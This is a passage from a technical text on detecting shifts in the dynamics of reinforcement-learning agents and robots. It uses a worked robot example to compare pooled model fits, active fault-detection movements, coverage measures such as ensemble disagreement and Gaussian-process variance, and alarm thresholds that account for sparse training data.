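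In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) attribute the difficulty to the rarity of "collisions", samples that share the same conditioning value. Collisions are impossible with continuous variables, and a grid world with millions of cells could be almost as hard if the agent visits most cells only once. With only two areas, a valid test is easy because engineers can compare the periods separately in each area.

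The theorem implies that a detector with a guaranteed false-alarm probability in every possible unchanged environment would be useless. Engineers therefore have to assume in advance that some environments won't occur. Few would object to excluding environments whose dynamics depend on the ninth decimal place of an input, but such assumptions become more doubtful as the new data get farther from the old.

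Suppose the engineers know that the drift varies by at most 0.5 per metre. They have four old visits at one spot and a very large number of new ones at another, and the averages differ by 3. If the spots are 2 metres apart, the distance can account for at most 1 of that difference. The remaining 2 is four standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a change. If the spots are 6 metres apart, the distance could account for the whole difference. A wrong assumption about how the drift varies is worse than no assumption. If the engineers had assumed the same drift everywhere, they would have counted the 10,000 visits to A as old visits to B, and the test would have given overwhelming evidence of a change in B that never happened.

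A common way to use smoothness is to divide the state space into small cells and treat all visits to a cell as repeats. The local permutation test that Kim and colleagues analyse shuffles the old and new labels within each cell many times and checks whether the real labels give an unusually large difference. Wide cells cause false alarms because the rule varies within them, and very narrow cells contain too few samples to detect a change. Cells also need to be narrower when there is more data. For example, in a cell one metre wide, the old visits might lie at one end and the new visits at the other, so that their averages differ by 0.5 even though the rule hasn't changed. With four visits from each period, this difference is 0.7 standard errors and goes unnoticed. With 400 from each, it is 7 standard errors, and the test raises a false alarm.

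Knowledge of physics can link states that are far apart. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone of unknown mass $m$ that moves along a line. In each time step of length $\tau$, a force $u$ changes its velocity by $\tau u / m$, plus a disturbance. Position does not appear in this expression, so a push in a new place can be compared with a push in an old one. The old and new data then only need to overlap in the quantities that enter the expression. When $u$ is zero, however, the drone's motion gives no information about its mass.

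The theorems also assume independent samples, but each of a robot's steps begins where the last one ended. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops tests for sequential data that check whether the transition rule or the rewards changed over time, and tries them on simulations with a one-dimensional state and two actions.

### Fitting one model to both periods

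Engineers can also refit the forward model on old and new transitions together. One model can fit both sets if the old data only had a coverage gap, because the same dynamics produced them. If the dynamics changed, no single model can fit both, because the same state and action lead to different outcomes wherever the sets overlap.

This is why the retrained robot model could learn the drift in B but could only predict 1.5 in A after the floor got wet. In A, the residuals average −1.5 on the data from before the floor got wet and +1.5 on the data from after.

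The overall error can hide this contradiction. If a share $\pi$ of the transitions in A comes from deployment, the pooled model predicts $3\pi$ there, and the average squared residual is

$$1 + 9\,\pi(1-\pi) .$$

With 10,000 old transitions and 100 new ones, the mean squared residual over all the data is only 1.09 times the noise variance, which looks like a good fit. But the 100 new residuals average 2.97 noise standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1, so comparing the two periods clearly shows that the model fits the new transitions poorly.

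*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) includes this procedure among several tests. The procedure pools the data from all environments, fits one regression and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in each environment. The paper also notes that different linear rules don't always produce different residuals. Suppose the robot's displacement used to equal its speed and now equals minus its speed, and it drives forwards and backwards equally often. The pooled model predicts 0, and the residuals have the same distribution in both periods. The engineers can see a difference only if they compare residuals at the same speed.

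A more formal version uses a second regression, which predicts the label $D$ from the state and action. Its output $\pi(s,a)$ is the share of transitions at that point that come from deployment. Let $m(s,a)$ be the pooled prediction of the next state. Multiplying the two regression errors gives a quantity whose average at each point is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(D-\pi)(s'-m) \mid s,a\big] = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta(s,a) .$$

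The product averages zero if nothing has changed. It also averages zero wherever only one period has data, because $\pi$ is then 0 or 1, so area B contributes nothing however much it has drifted. Where both periods have data, multiplying $\pi(1-\pi)$ by the total number of visits, $n+k$, gives $nk/(n+k)$ again.

Shah and Peters propose a test that averages such products over all the data and divides the average by its standard error. If nothing has changed and both regressions are accurate enough, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The regressions are accurate enough if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is now the total number of samples, so each regression can converge fairly slowly. Engineers still need an assumption about smoothness, but they make it through the familiar task of choosing a regression method that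 predicts well.

The test takes one average, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the drift rose by 3 in one half of A and fell by 3 in the other, the average could be zero. Zhu and Zhao avoid this by testing whether the product averages zero at every point. They also replace the next state with a target from flow matching, a method that trains a network to move random noise step by step until it has the distribution of the data. This lets the test detect changes in the spread of outcomes as well as in their average. They evaluate the networks only on data not used to fit them.

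The result of a pooled fit depends on the model's inputs. With equally many transitions from A and B, a model without location as an input would predict 1.5 in both, and the two data sets would seem to contradict each other although nothing had changed. Too many inputs can hide a real change. Suppose the model also receives the battery level, which was always above half in training and has always been below half since. The model can then fit the changed A perfectly by attributing the drift of 3 to the low battery. Because the old and new data no longer overlap once battery level is an input, we can no longer tell from the data whether the battery or something else is responsible.

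In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that old transitions contradicted new ones when they trained world models. Their agents could reach two goals, worth 4 and 2. In the second phase, the first goal was worth only 1, and the agents trained only in the area around it. The reward changed rather than the dynamics, but the model has to learn both from stored transitions. Old transitions still showed the reward of 4, and the mixture produced a wrong model. Discarding the oldest data everywhere removed the conflict but made the model forget the rest of the environment.

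Their solution deletes old samples only in the neighbourhood of new ones. It improved adaptation in several agents, including DreamerV2. The rule works for both causes of an error, so the agent doesn't have to identify which one occurred. When A changes, new transitions gradually replace the outdated ones. In B there are no old neighbours to delete, so the data from A remain.

Some forward models keep learning during deployment, and their residuals shrink after either kind of surprise. A model that predicts the average of the last 20 displacements will predict about 3 after 20 steps in either B or the changed A. The fall in error shows that the new outcomes are learnable, but not whether the environment changed or the model had too little training data. An updated model will also learn to predict the readings of a faulty sensor, as *Staying Alive* (2025) notes. The paper, which updates a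 neural network as a physical system drifts, recommends combining updates with fault detection and checks on the data.

Engineers learn more by testing the updated model on old data, but a network that trains only on new transitions from B may lose its accuracy in A, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Its errors on the old data would then look like a contradiction between the old and new data. Training on both sets together avoids this.

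### Returning to familiar states

If an alarm goes off in a poorly covered region, the agent can return to states with plenty of training data and check the predictions there. In area A, the old average is almost exact, so a drift of 3 amounts to 3 standard deviations after one step and more than 13 after 20 steps.

The table shows three histories that give the robot the same residuals in B, where the model has no data and predicts 0.

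| History | Average residual in B | Average residual on return to A |
|---|---|---|
| No change: the drift in B was always 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The drift in B alone rose from 0 to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The drift rose from 0 to 3 in both areas | 3 | 3 |

Large residuals in A are good evidence of a dynamics shift, because the model's error there is known to be small. Normal residuals in A rule out a change that affects every area, but they can't show whether B changed. The return test therefore works well for changes in gravity or in friction throughout a building, and for a worn joint, which the robot carries with it. It misses a wet patch or a moved obstacle in B. It can also miss a temporary change, such as a gust of wind that stops before the robot returns to A.

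Overlap applies to state-action pairs, so the robot has to repeat actions it has already taken in the same states. Reversing through a corridor it has only driven through forwards would be another coverage gap.

### Choosing actions that reveal a change

A change can stay hidden even in familiar states if the policy never uses the part that changed. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change "dormant" when the current policy produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories with and without it. For example, a robot may have a weak joint that its present task doesn't require. Passive observation can't reveal the fault, so the agent has to move the joint to detect it.

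Control engineers have long designed such tests, which they call active fault detection. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) gives the example of a driver who lightly taps the brakes to expose a fault that normal driving conceals. Its method chooses control inputs that make the possible faults easier to distinguish. In simulations of a two-tank water system and a Mars satellite, it identified faults faster and failed less often than passive methods. Münster's *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) also chooses inputs to make faults easier to detect. Münster notes that uncertainty in the model and variability in the data can hide small faults when the observation period is limited.

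Researchers later applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) observed that existing methods followed a fixed policy and detected changes only passively. They argued that an agent should weigh reward against detection when it chooses its actions.

In Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, the experiment has to decide between two explanations of the same failure. A robot has learned to lift blocks of many different masses and now fails to lift one. The block may be heavy, which is within its experience, or one of its motors may be broken. The method has two steps:

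1. It finds the training environments that most resemble the new one, which in this case contain heavy blocks.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions whose results split these environments and the new one into two clearly separate groups. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the method concludes that something has changed that was constant in training.

In tests with a simulated three-fingered robot, the method produced no false alarms and detected every change in the rate at which the sensors updated. It was weaker on small changes, often missing a body mass 20% above or below normal in two simulated walking robots. Some of the learned experiments made physical sense. For example, a simulated robot learned to let itself fall in order to detect a change in gravity regardless of mass. A baseline that trained a forward model on each environment and compared the models' predictions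 either missed many changes or raised many false alarms.

The method gets its overlap by performing the same actions in the old environments and the new one. That is possible in a simulator, but an engineer with a deployed robot usually can't recreate its training conditions.

Nguyen and Huynh instead prepare a library of test movements, each of which uses one part of the machine. They predict the response of a healthy machine and that of a machine with a particular fault. If $r$ is the difference between the observed and the healthy response, and $h$ is the difference that the fault would cause, the score is

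$$S = \frac{\langle r, h \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

The score measures how far the residual points in the direction of the fault, so even a large residual scores close to zero if it points in an unrelated direction. After each movement, the method updates the probability of each fault and chooses the next movement by how much it should reduce the expected loss per unit of cost.

They weakened individual motors in six simulated robots and compared this method with choosing movements at random from the same library. The table shows the share of faults each method detected.

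| Simulated robot | Chosen movements | Random movements |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Ant | 55.5% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 30.5% |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The rates cover only trials with a fault, so they don't show how often the method raises false alarms. On Humanoid, three competing methods that also choose their movements detected 20% to 24% of the faults, more than this one did. The method also assumes that at most one part has failed. In two other simulators, its advantage in later tasks disappeared when the fault was mild, because the response was then close to the noise.

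A test movement must meet the same overlap condition as any other action. If the machine never performed the movement before deployment, an unexpected response may only mean that the model predicts it badly. Engineers can prevent this with little effort by recording each movement a few times while the machine is known to be healthy. By the calculation for the two areas, four recordings are enough to make a change of three times the noise stand out by up to six standard deviations.

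*DARLING* (2026) builds such records continuously. At regular intervals, its agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random, and a separate change detector monitors the outcomes of each state-action pair at each stage of the episode. Each detector compares new outcomes only with earlier ones from the same pair and stage. When the agent reaches a pair for the first time, there are no earlier outcomes for comparison, so the visit becomes the first entry in the record.

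## Adjusting alarms for how much training data lies nearby

The robot has no earlier visits to area B, so it can't compare old and new outcomes there. A detector can still estimate how much training data lies near the current state and action, and treat a large residual as weaker evidence of change where data is sparse. This removes many false alarms, but it can't show whether a poorly covered area has changed, so the detector also misses real changes there.

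### Six measures of coverage

Each measure in the table depends only on the current state and action, so engineers can calculate it before seeing the step's outcome. In the formulas, $x$ is a state-action pair written as $d$ numbers, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the pairs in the training data.

| Measure | Formula | Value where data are thin | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | $n(s,a)$ | low | In a continuous space, almost no pair occurs twice |
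| Kernel density | $\frac{1}{n\ell^d}\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{\ell}\right)$ | low | Needs far more data as $d$ grows |
| Mahalanobis distance | $(x-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu)$ | high | Treats the data as a single elliptical cloud |
| Random network distillation | $\lVert \hat g(x)-g(x)\rVert^2$ | high | Has no natural scale |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert \hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\rVert^2$ | high | Members can agree and all be wrong |
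| Gaussian-process variance | $k(x,x)-k_n(x)^{\top}(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(x)$ | high | Depends on an assumed scale and similarity |

Counts work well in the two-area example, where $n$ is 10,000 in A and 0 in B. Researchers have long rewarded exploring agents with bonuses of $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for reaching rarely visited states. The second bonus is proportional to the standard error of an average of $n$ displacements. Burda and colleagues point out that outside small environments, an agent visits most states at most once. "Pseudo-counts" address this by deriving a count from a density model, so a state the agent has never visited can have a positive count if it resembles visited ones.

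A kernel density estimate places a small bump $K$ of width $\ell$ on every training point and adds the bumps up. It can follow data of any shape, but it needs neighbours. Suppose 10,000 training points lie evenly in a cube with sides of length 1. A neighbourhood with sides of 0.2 then contains 2,000 points on average in one dimension, 400 in two, and 0.03 in eight, which is the number of coordinates in LunarLander's state. Real data are less evenly spread, which helps, but the estimate still gets worse with each added coordinate. Wider bumps find more neighbours and also smooth over the gaps that the measure should reveal. (Methods that reweight old data by a ratio of two densities face the same problem.)

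The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average training point $\mu$, in units of the data's spread $\Sigma$. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. This measure needs much less data than a density estimate, but it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. If half the training positions cluster around −5 and half around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. The empty point midway between the clusters then has a squared distance of 0, while the cluster centres have a squared distance of 0.96, so the gap appears to be the best-covered place.

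Mittag and colleagues applied this distance to combined state-action vectors and called the result an "occupancy" score. They wanted it to detect when an agent has entered unfamiliar territory where its forward model still predicts perfectly, which can't be detected from the residual. Adding it to their transition score brought no discernible benefit.

Random network distillation estimates how well the training data cover an input from the error on a prediction problem with a known answer. A network $g$ with fixed random weights maps each input to a list of numbers, and another network $\hat g$ learns to copy its outputs on the training data. The copy is usually poor on inputs unlike the training data. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained $\hat g$ on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that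 digit fell as they included more examples.

Because $g$ has no randomness, the noise in area C would not make C look unfamiliar. A sufficiently powerful training method could in principle copy $g$ even in gaps in the training data, which would make the error vanish there, but Burda and colleagues found that ordinary gradient-based training did not. In practice, the size of the error also varies greatly between environments. The error can rank inputs by familiarity, but it doesn't give the forward model's likely error in metres or degrees.

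Ensemble disagreement is measured in the forward model's own units. Engineers train several models from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. The models agree where the data determine the answer, but elsewhere they may or may not extrapolate in different directions. Suppose five models are trained only on resampled data from A, and all fall back on the average training target in unfamiliar places, as the networks that Kang and colleagues studied tended to do. Each predicts about 0 in B, and they differ by about 0.01 there, just as they do in A. This low disagreement suggests the same confidence in both places, even though the predictions in B are wrong by about 3.

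A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how similar any two inputs are. In the formula, $K_n$ contains the similarities among the training inputs, and $k_n(x)$ contains those between the training inputs and $x$. The variance starts at its prior value, $k(x,x)$, and each nearby training point lowers it. It depends on where the training inputs lie but not on the recorded outcomes, which do not appear in the formula.

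For the robot, suppose the engineers give each area's drift a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and assume that one area says nothing about the other. After $n$ visits to an area, the variance of its drift is

$$v = \frac{9}{9n+1},$$

which is 0.0001 in A and 9 in B. If they had instead assumed that the two areas were nearly identical, the variance in B would be close to 0, and the model would be as overconfident as the ensemble.

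### Dividing the residual by the uncertainty

The most direct way to use such a variance is to put it in the score. An outcome can differ from the prediction because of noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, or because the model is uncertain about the average outcome, with variance $v$. The normalised residual divides by both together:

$$z = \frac{|r|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a) + v(s,a)}} .$$

A residual of 3 scores $3/\sqrt{1.0001}$, or about 3, in A and $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ in B. With the threshold at 3, the detector still raises an alarm on half of the steps in A after the drift there changes to 3. In B, which hasn't changed, it used to raise an alarm on half of the steps and now does so on almost none.

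However, a residual in B now has to reach about 9.5 to score 3. If the drift there rises from 3 to 6, only 0.02% of steps raise an alarm, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment. The table shows how quickly a few training visits to B would restore the detector's sensitivity. It assumes that the model predicts the Gaussian process's best estimate of the drift, and it averages over the noise in the training visits.

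| Training visits to B | Variance $v$ | Residual needed for an alarm | Steps with an alarm, drift still 3 | Steps with an alarm, drift now 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9.5 | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.3% | 50% |

This trade-off arises wherever the training data leave the average outcome uncertain. The detector has to tolerate every residual that an unchanged environment could plausibly produce, so a real change can go undetected if its residuals fall within that range. Better normalisation can't avoid this, because the same residuals cause both the false alarms and the missed changes. Only more information can, such as old data from B or outside knowledge. If a survey had estimated the drift in B at 3, give or take 0.5, the model could predict 3 there, and an error of about 3.4 would be enough to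 trigger an alarm. The detector would then raise an alarm on 36% of steps after the drift rose to 6.

Waiting longer doesn't help in B either. Averaging 20 residuals cuts the variance from noise to 0.05, but they all contain the same model error, so its variance of 9 remains. The correct score for an average residual of 3 is $3/\sqrt{9.05}$, or about 1.0, in B, compared with 13 in A.

This makes it easy to pool scores incorrectly. If a detector normalises each step and then treats the 20 scores as independent, it multiplies 0.95 by $\sqrt{20}$ and gets 4.2, which brings back the false alarm that the adjustment had removed from the single steps.

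### A change trigger that scales with uncertainty

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, use a threshold of this kind to decide when old data have become useless. Bayesian optimisation looks for the input that gives the best value of an unknown function, for example the settings that make a controller perform best. A Gaussian process estimates the function from the trials so far. If the function changes, earlier trials become misleading, so the algorithm discards them and starts again when a new result $y$ is too far from the prediction $\mu(x)$:

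$$|y - \mu(x)| > c_t\,\big(\sqrt{v(x)} + \sigma\big), \qquad c_t = \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{\pi^2 t^2}{3\delta}} .$$

Here $t$ counts the trials since the last restart and $\pi$ is the constant 3.14.... The factor $c_t$ grows slowly with $t$ so that the probability of even one false restart over the whole run is at most $\delta$ if the function never changes and the prior is correct.

The guarantee makes the rule less sensitive. With $\delta = 0.1$ and the robot's 10,000 training steps, $c_t$ is about 6.6, so a residual has to exceed 6.7 in A and 26 in B. A change of 3 in the drift of A would hardly ever trigger the rule on a given step, so the rule suits changes that are large compared with the noise. In one test, Brunzema and colleagues tuned a controller for a simulated cart and pole, and made the friction in its bearing 2.5 times as large after 100 trials. Their algorithm detected the change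 and performed best of the algorithms they compared over 50 runs. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) reuses the trigger with an optimiser that starts from a controller known to be safe.

Brunzema and colleagues note that the trigger detects a change only at the input being tried. Their algorithm adds to this limitation because it selects inputs with a high predicted value or high uncertainty, and the threshold is highest at the inputs it selects for their uncertainty.

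The trigger also needs a prior with roughly the right scale. Brunzema and colleagues compared algorithms on a benchmark of stock prices and noticed that the prices ranged from 19 to 250, although every algorithm assumed a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Under that assumption, ordinary prices look almost impossible. The robot's normalised residual has the same weakness. If the prior standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, about 11% of the steps in the unchanged B would still raise an alarm. If it were 10, a residual would have to reach 30 to raise one.

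### Whether learned uncertainty tracks coverage

Large world models rarely come with an exact Gaussian process, so engineers usually rely on ensemble disagreement. Dividing by this disagreement works only if it ranks easy and hard cases correctly and is about as large as the model's actual error.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested this on a published world model of a four-legged robot. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the disagreement among the model's five ensemble members ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was much too small. Even one step ahead, Singh had to multiply it by 6.6 before 68% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, as they should for a normal distribution. If the robot's ensemble understated its uncertainty in B by the same factor, it would report a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 3, and 38% of the steps there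 would still raise an alarm.

Part of the reason is that each of the five members shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so their predictions can differ only in how they process the shared part's output. In Singh's own ensembles, fully separate members gave error estimates that were closer to the actual errors but still too low.

The estimate of noise, the other term in the denominator, failed for a different reason. The published code trains each member by drawing a sample from its predicted distribution and penalising the squared error of that sample. For a predicted mean $\mu$, a predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and a target $y$, the expected penalty is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, no matter how noisy the environment is.

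Singh also tried to correct the disagreement by multiplying it by a separate factor for each forecast length. The factor rose from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps, so no single constant would have worked for every length. This matters for detectors that score forecasts several steps ahead, such as Domberg and Schildbach's, which uses 16-step forecasts. When Singh fitted the factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, however, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, rather than the expected 95%. Alarm thresholds lie in the tails of the distribution, so a detector using the corrected uncertainty would still raise too many alarms.

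Even the ranking of errors by model disagreement can fail away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five models ranked their future errors. The correlation was 0.678 on data like the task policy's, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, on data from random behaviour in the environment. Combining disagreement with a separate measure of closeness to the training data, weighted equally, ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

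In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in the kind of world model that Dreamer agents use. When they started imagined episodes from unfamiliar states, the model's predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell while prediction error grew, because the imagined state was familiar but the real robot would have been somewhere else. A detector that forecasts several steps ahead should therefore measure coverage at the states the agent actually reached.

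Khan and Šiljak did not find this drift in their model of the pusher and the T-shaped block. Over 50 imagined steps, disagreement kept growing, although it became a poor guide to which predictions were worst. Their experiments also show how disagreement responds to each cause of error:

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 3.6 |
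| Unfamiliar sequences of actions | × 2.6 | × 1.2 | × 2.2 |

The last column follows from the other two. Dividing by disagreement separates two cases that looked almost the same before, and in the right direction. It is far from a full correction, since the error from unfamiliar actions still looks more than twice as large as normal. (The forecasts also differ in length, as before, so the comparison is rough.)

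Khan and Šiljak present the drop in disagreement on the slippery floor as a failure, because engineers often use disagreement to warn a robot that its world has changed. They set the alarm's false-alarm rate at 5%, but it went off in only 2% of episodes on the slippery floor. A measure of data coverage, however, should not respond to the floor itself. The members of an ensemble predict from the current inputs, so changed dynamics can affect their disagreement only by leading the agent to different inputs. Mittag and colleagues suggest that ensembles often disagree more under shifted dynamics as well as where data are thin. That can happen when the shift pushes the agent into unfamiliar states.

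A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did in the same set of tests.

### The minimum error over sampled predictions

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes uncertainty into account without dividing by anything. Each of its $M$ members predicts a normal distribution over next states and draws $K$ samples from it. Mittag and colleagues give the score as the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest sample:

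$$z_t = \min_{1 \le j \le MK} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_{MK}$ are the samples pooled from all the members. The score is low if any one sample is close to the outcome. If the members disagree widely, or if each predicts a lot of noise, the samples cover a wide range and one of them is probably close. If all the members confidently make the same wrong prediction, the samples cluster in the wrong place and even the nearest one is some distance from the outcome.

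Suppose each of an ensemble's five members draws 20 samples in area B and predicts noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot moves by 3. The table compares an ensemble whose members agree with one whose members don't.

| Average displacement each member predicts | Average squared error of the samples | Typical minimum squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.30 |
| −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 18 | 0.001 |

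The minimum lowers the second ensemble's score because of its uncertainty, whereas an average over the samples would raise it. The normalised residual would also give the second ensemble a lower score, 1 compared with 3 for the first. The minimum and the normalised residual therefore both depend on the members disagreeing in B, and neither removes the false alarm if all the members predict 0.

The minimum also makes real changes look small. After the drift in A changes to 3, the typical score there is 0.30 too, because some of the 100 samples reach about 2.5 through noise alone. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest held-out score. Among 10,000 held-out steps, a few would have residuals near 4 and scores above 1, so the threshold would be above 1 and most steps in A after the change would stay below it. PEDM is better suited to detecting severe disturbances, its original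 purpose, than small ones.

### Suppressing or relabelling alarms

A simpler design leaves the residual unchanged and adds a check on coverage. If the residual is large and coverage is high, the detector reports a possible change in the dynamics. If coverage is low, it either raises no alarm or reports an unfamiliar region.

The check has a well-known forerunner in research on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. A policy that practises inside a learned model can discover places where the model wrongly promises a high reward. To prevent this, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, sort all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. Any imagined episode that enters an unknown pair ends at once with a large penalty. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that

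$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \alpha ,$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model, $P$ is the true dynamics and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. In the robot's area A, this distance is at most about 0.004 if the model's average is off by 0.01. In B it is 0.87.

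Because the model's accuracy must be guaranteed, B would still be unknown if its true drift had been 0. The model would have been exactly right there, but nobody could have established this from the data. Kidambi and colleagues say that such a guarantee depends on nearby data and on a good representation of the state, for example one based on physics. In practice, they replaced the guarantee with a threshold on the largest difference between any two members of an ensemble, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. This brings back the problem of members agreeing on a wrong prediction.

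*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to agents that keep collecting data. Its method stops each imagined episode once the disagreement between the members' predicted distributions passes a threshold. Both methods show how to mark the region where a forward model's errors are informative, although neither was built to detect a changed environment.

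With such a check, the robot's detector raises no false alarms about changed dynamics in B, but it also misses any real changes there. Relabelling an alarm, unlike silencing it, tells the operator that the detector can't detect changes where the robot is. Wang and colleagues recommend that a system respond to excessive uncertainty by observing again, planning less far ahead or switching to a fallback.

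The check can also hide a real change. In the earlier example, a wind raises the drift in A to 3 and blows the robot into B. Each step in A has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, so the detector has a 75% chance of raising at least one if the robot leaves after two steps, and a 99.9% chance if it leaves after ten. Once the robot is in B, the check blocks further alarms. If the software also clears earlier alarms when coverage falls, it deletes the only evidence of the wind. The check should use the state and action at the start of each step. The step that carries the robot from A into B begins in a well-covered state, so its residual is good evidence, but a check based on where the robot lands would discard it.

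Some systems deliberately leave the residual unadjusted. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the predicted and observed internal states at each step and becomes more cautious as the difference grows. It only has to detect that the model is currently unreliable, which can result from either sparse training data or changed dynamics.

### Separate thresholds for regions and times

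Unlike B, the noisy area C has enough data for its own threshold. With a single threshold of 3, about 34% of the steps in C raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. If the engineers set C's threshold from held-out steps in that area, it rises to about 9.5 and the false-alarm rate there drops to 0.3%. The threshold in A stays at 3, so the detector loses no sensitivity in A.

A threshold set on all the data together can't achieve this when few of the held-out steps come from C. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a world model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in rare situations that matter for safety.

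Setting a separate threshold for each region requires held-out data from all of them. To match A's rate of one false alarm per 370 clean steps, the engineers need at least about 370 held-out steps from the region. They have none from B, so they would have to use another region's threshold or suppress alarms in B. Separate thresholds correct for noise and moderately poor predictions, but not for a complete lack of data.

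Dividing an episode by time is easier than dividing the state space, since every full-length episode supplies a score at every time step. Mittag and colleagues calculate how many clean standard deviations each score lies from the clean average at its time step. This corrects for the tendency of prediction errors to rise late in an episode, for example when the agent touches the ground. The correction added 0.009 to the AUROC in their tests.

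*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over time in a monitor for robot failures. One set of successful runs gives the average score at each time step, and a separate set determines how far above that average the threshold must be. The method guarantees that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will raise any alarm, provided that the new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means that nothing systematic distinguishes the two.

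Time can stand in for place only while the agent keeps the schedule it had in training. Suppose the robot spent the first half of every training episode in A and the second half in C, so the engineers have a threshold of 3 for the first half and 9.5 for the second. If the deployed robot reaches C early, 34% of its steps there raise a false alarm. If it is still in A late in the episode and the drift changes to 3, the detector almost always misses the change.

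### Reading coverage and residual together

Coverage and the residual are each a matter of degree, but the four extreme combinations support clearly different conclusions.

| | Small residual | Large residual |
|---|---|---|
| **High coverage** | Evidence that the dynamics have not changed at this state and action | Evidence of a dynamics shift, unless noise or a poorly fitted model explains it |
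| **Low coverage** | The prediction was right, possibly by luck, which says little about change | The model is wrong here, and the cause remains open |

In the robot example, suppose that a change in dynamics adds a random amount to the drift, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The next table shows, for each case, how many times more probable a residual is if the dynamics have changed than if they haven't. Values above 1 favour a change and values below 1 count against it.

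| | Residual of 0 | Residual of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A (10,000 training visits)** | 0.32 | 18 |
| **B (no training visits)** | 0.73 | 0.90 |

In A, a single residual of 3 multiplies the odds of a change by 18. Noise alone produces a residual at least that large about once in 370 steps, so one isn't proof, but a second or third soon gives enough evidence to conclude that the dynamics changed. Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor belongs in this cell, because the error rose while the ensemble classified the inputs as familiar. Even with plenty of data, a network that is too small to fit a region's dynamics, or that was trained badly, will make large errors there without any change. Engineers can check for this by looking at its errors on held-out transitions from the same region.

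A small residual in A is weaker evidence per step, with a ratio of 0.32, but the evidence accumulates. After 20 steps with an average residual of 0, the ratio is 0.07. This evidence covers only the states and actions the robot has tried, so a joint it hasn't moved could still be faulty.

In B, both ratios are close to 1. A small residual may mean that the model happened to extrapolate correctly, or that a change happened to cancel its error, as when the drift falls from 3 to 0. A residual of 3 is very slight evidence against a change, because the engineers' prior already allowed for errors of that size. A residual in B would have to reach about 11.7 to be as strong a sign of change as a residual of 3 in A. More steps in B barely help, since even an unlimited number with an average residual of 3 would only move the ratio from 0.90 to 0.91.

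## Comparing old and new transitions while correcting for visitation

Once the deployed agent has recorded some transitions, engineers can compare them with the old ones without a forward model. They first have to estimate and remove the effect of changed visitation, which can make the two sets differ even when the dynamics are the same. Some of the resulting tests limit the rate of false alarms, but all of them still need old data from the region being tested.

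### Two classifiers and a subtraction

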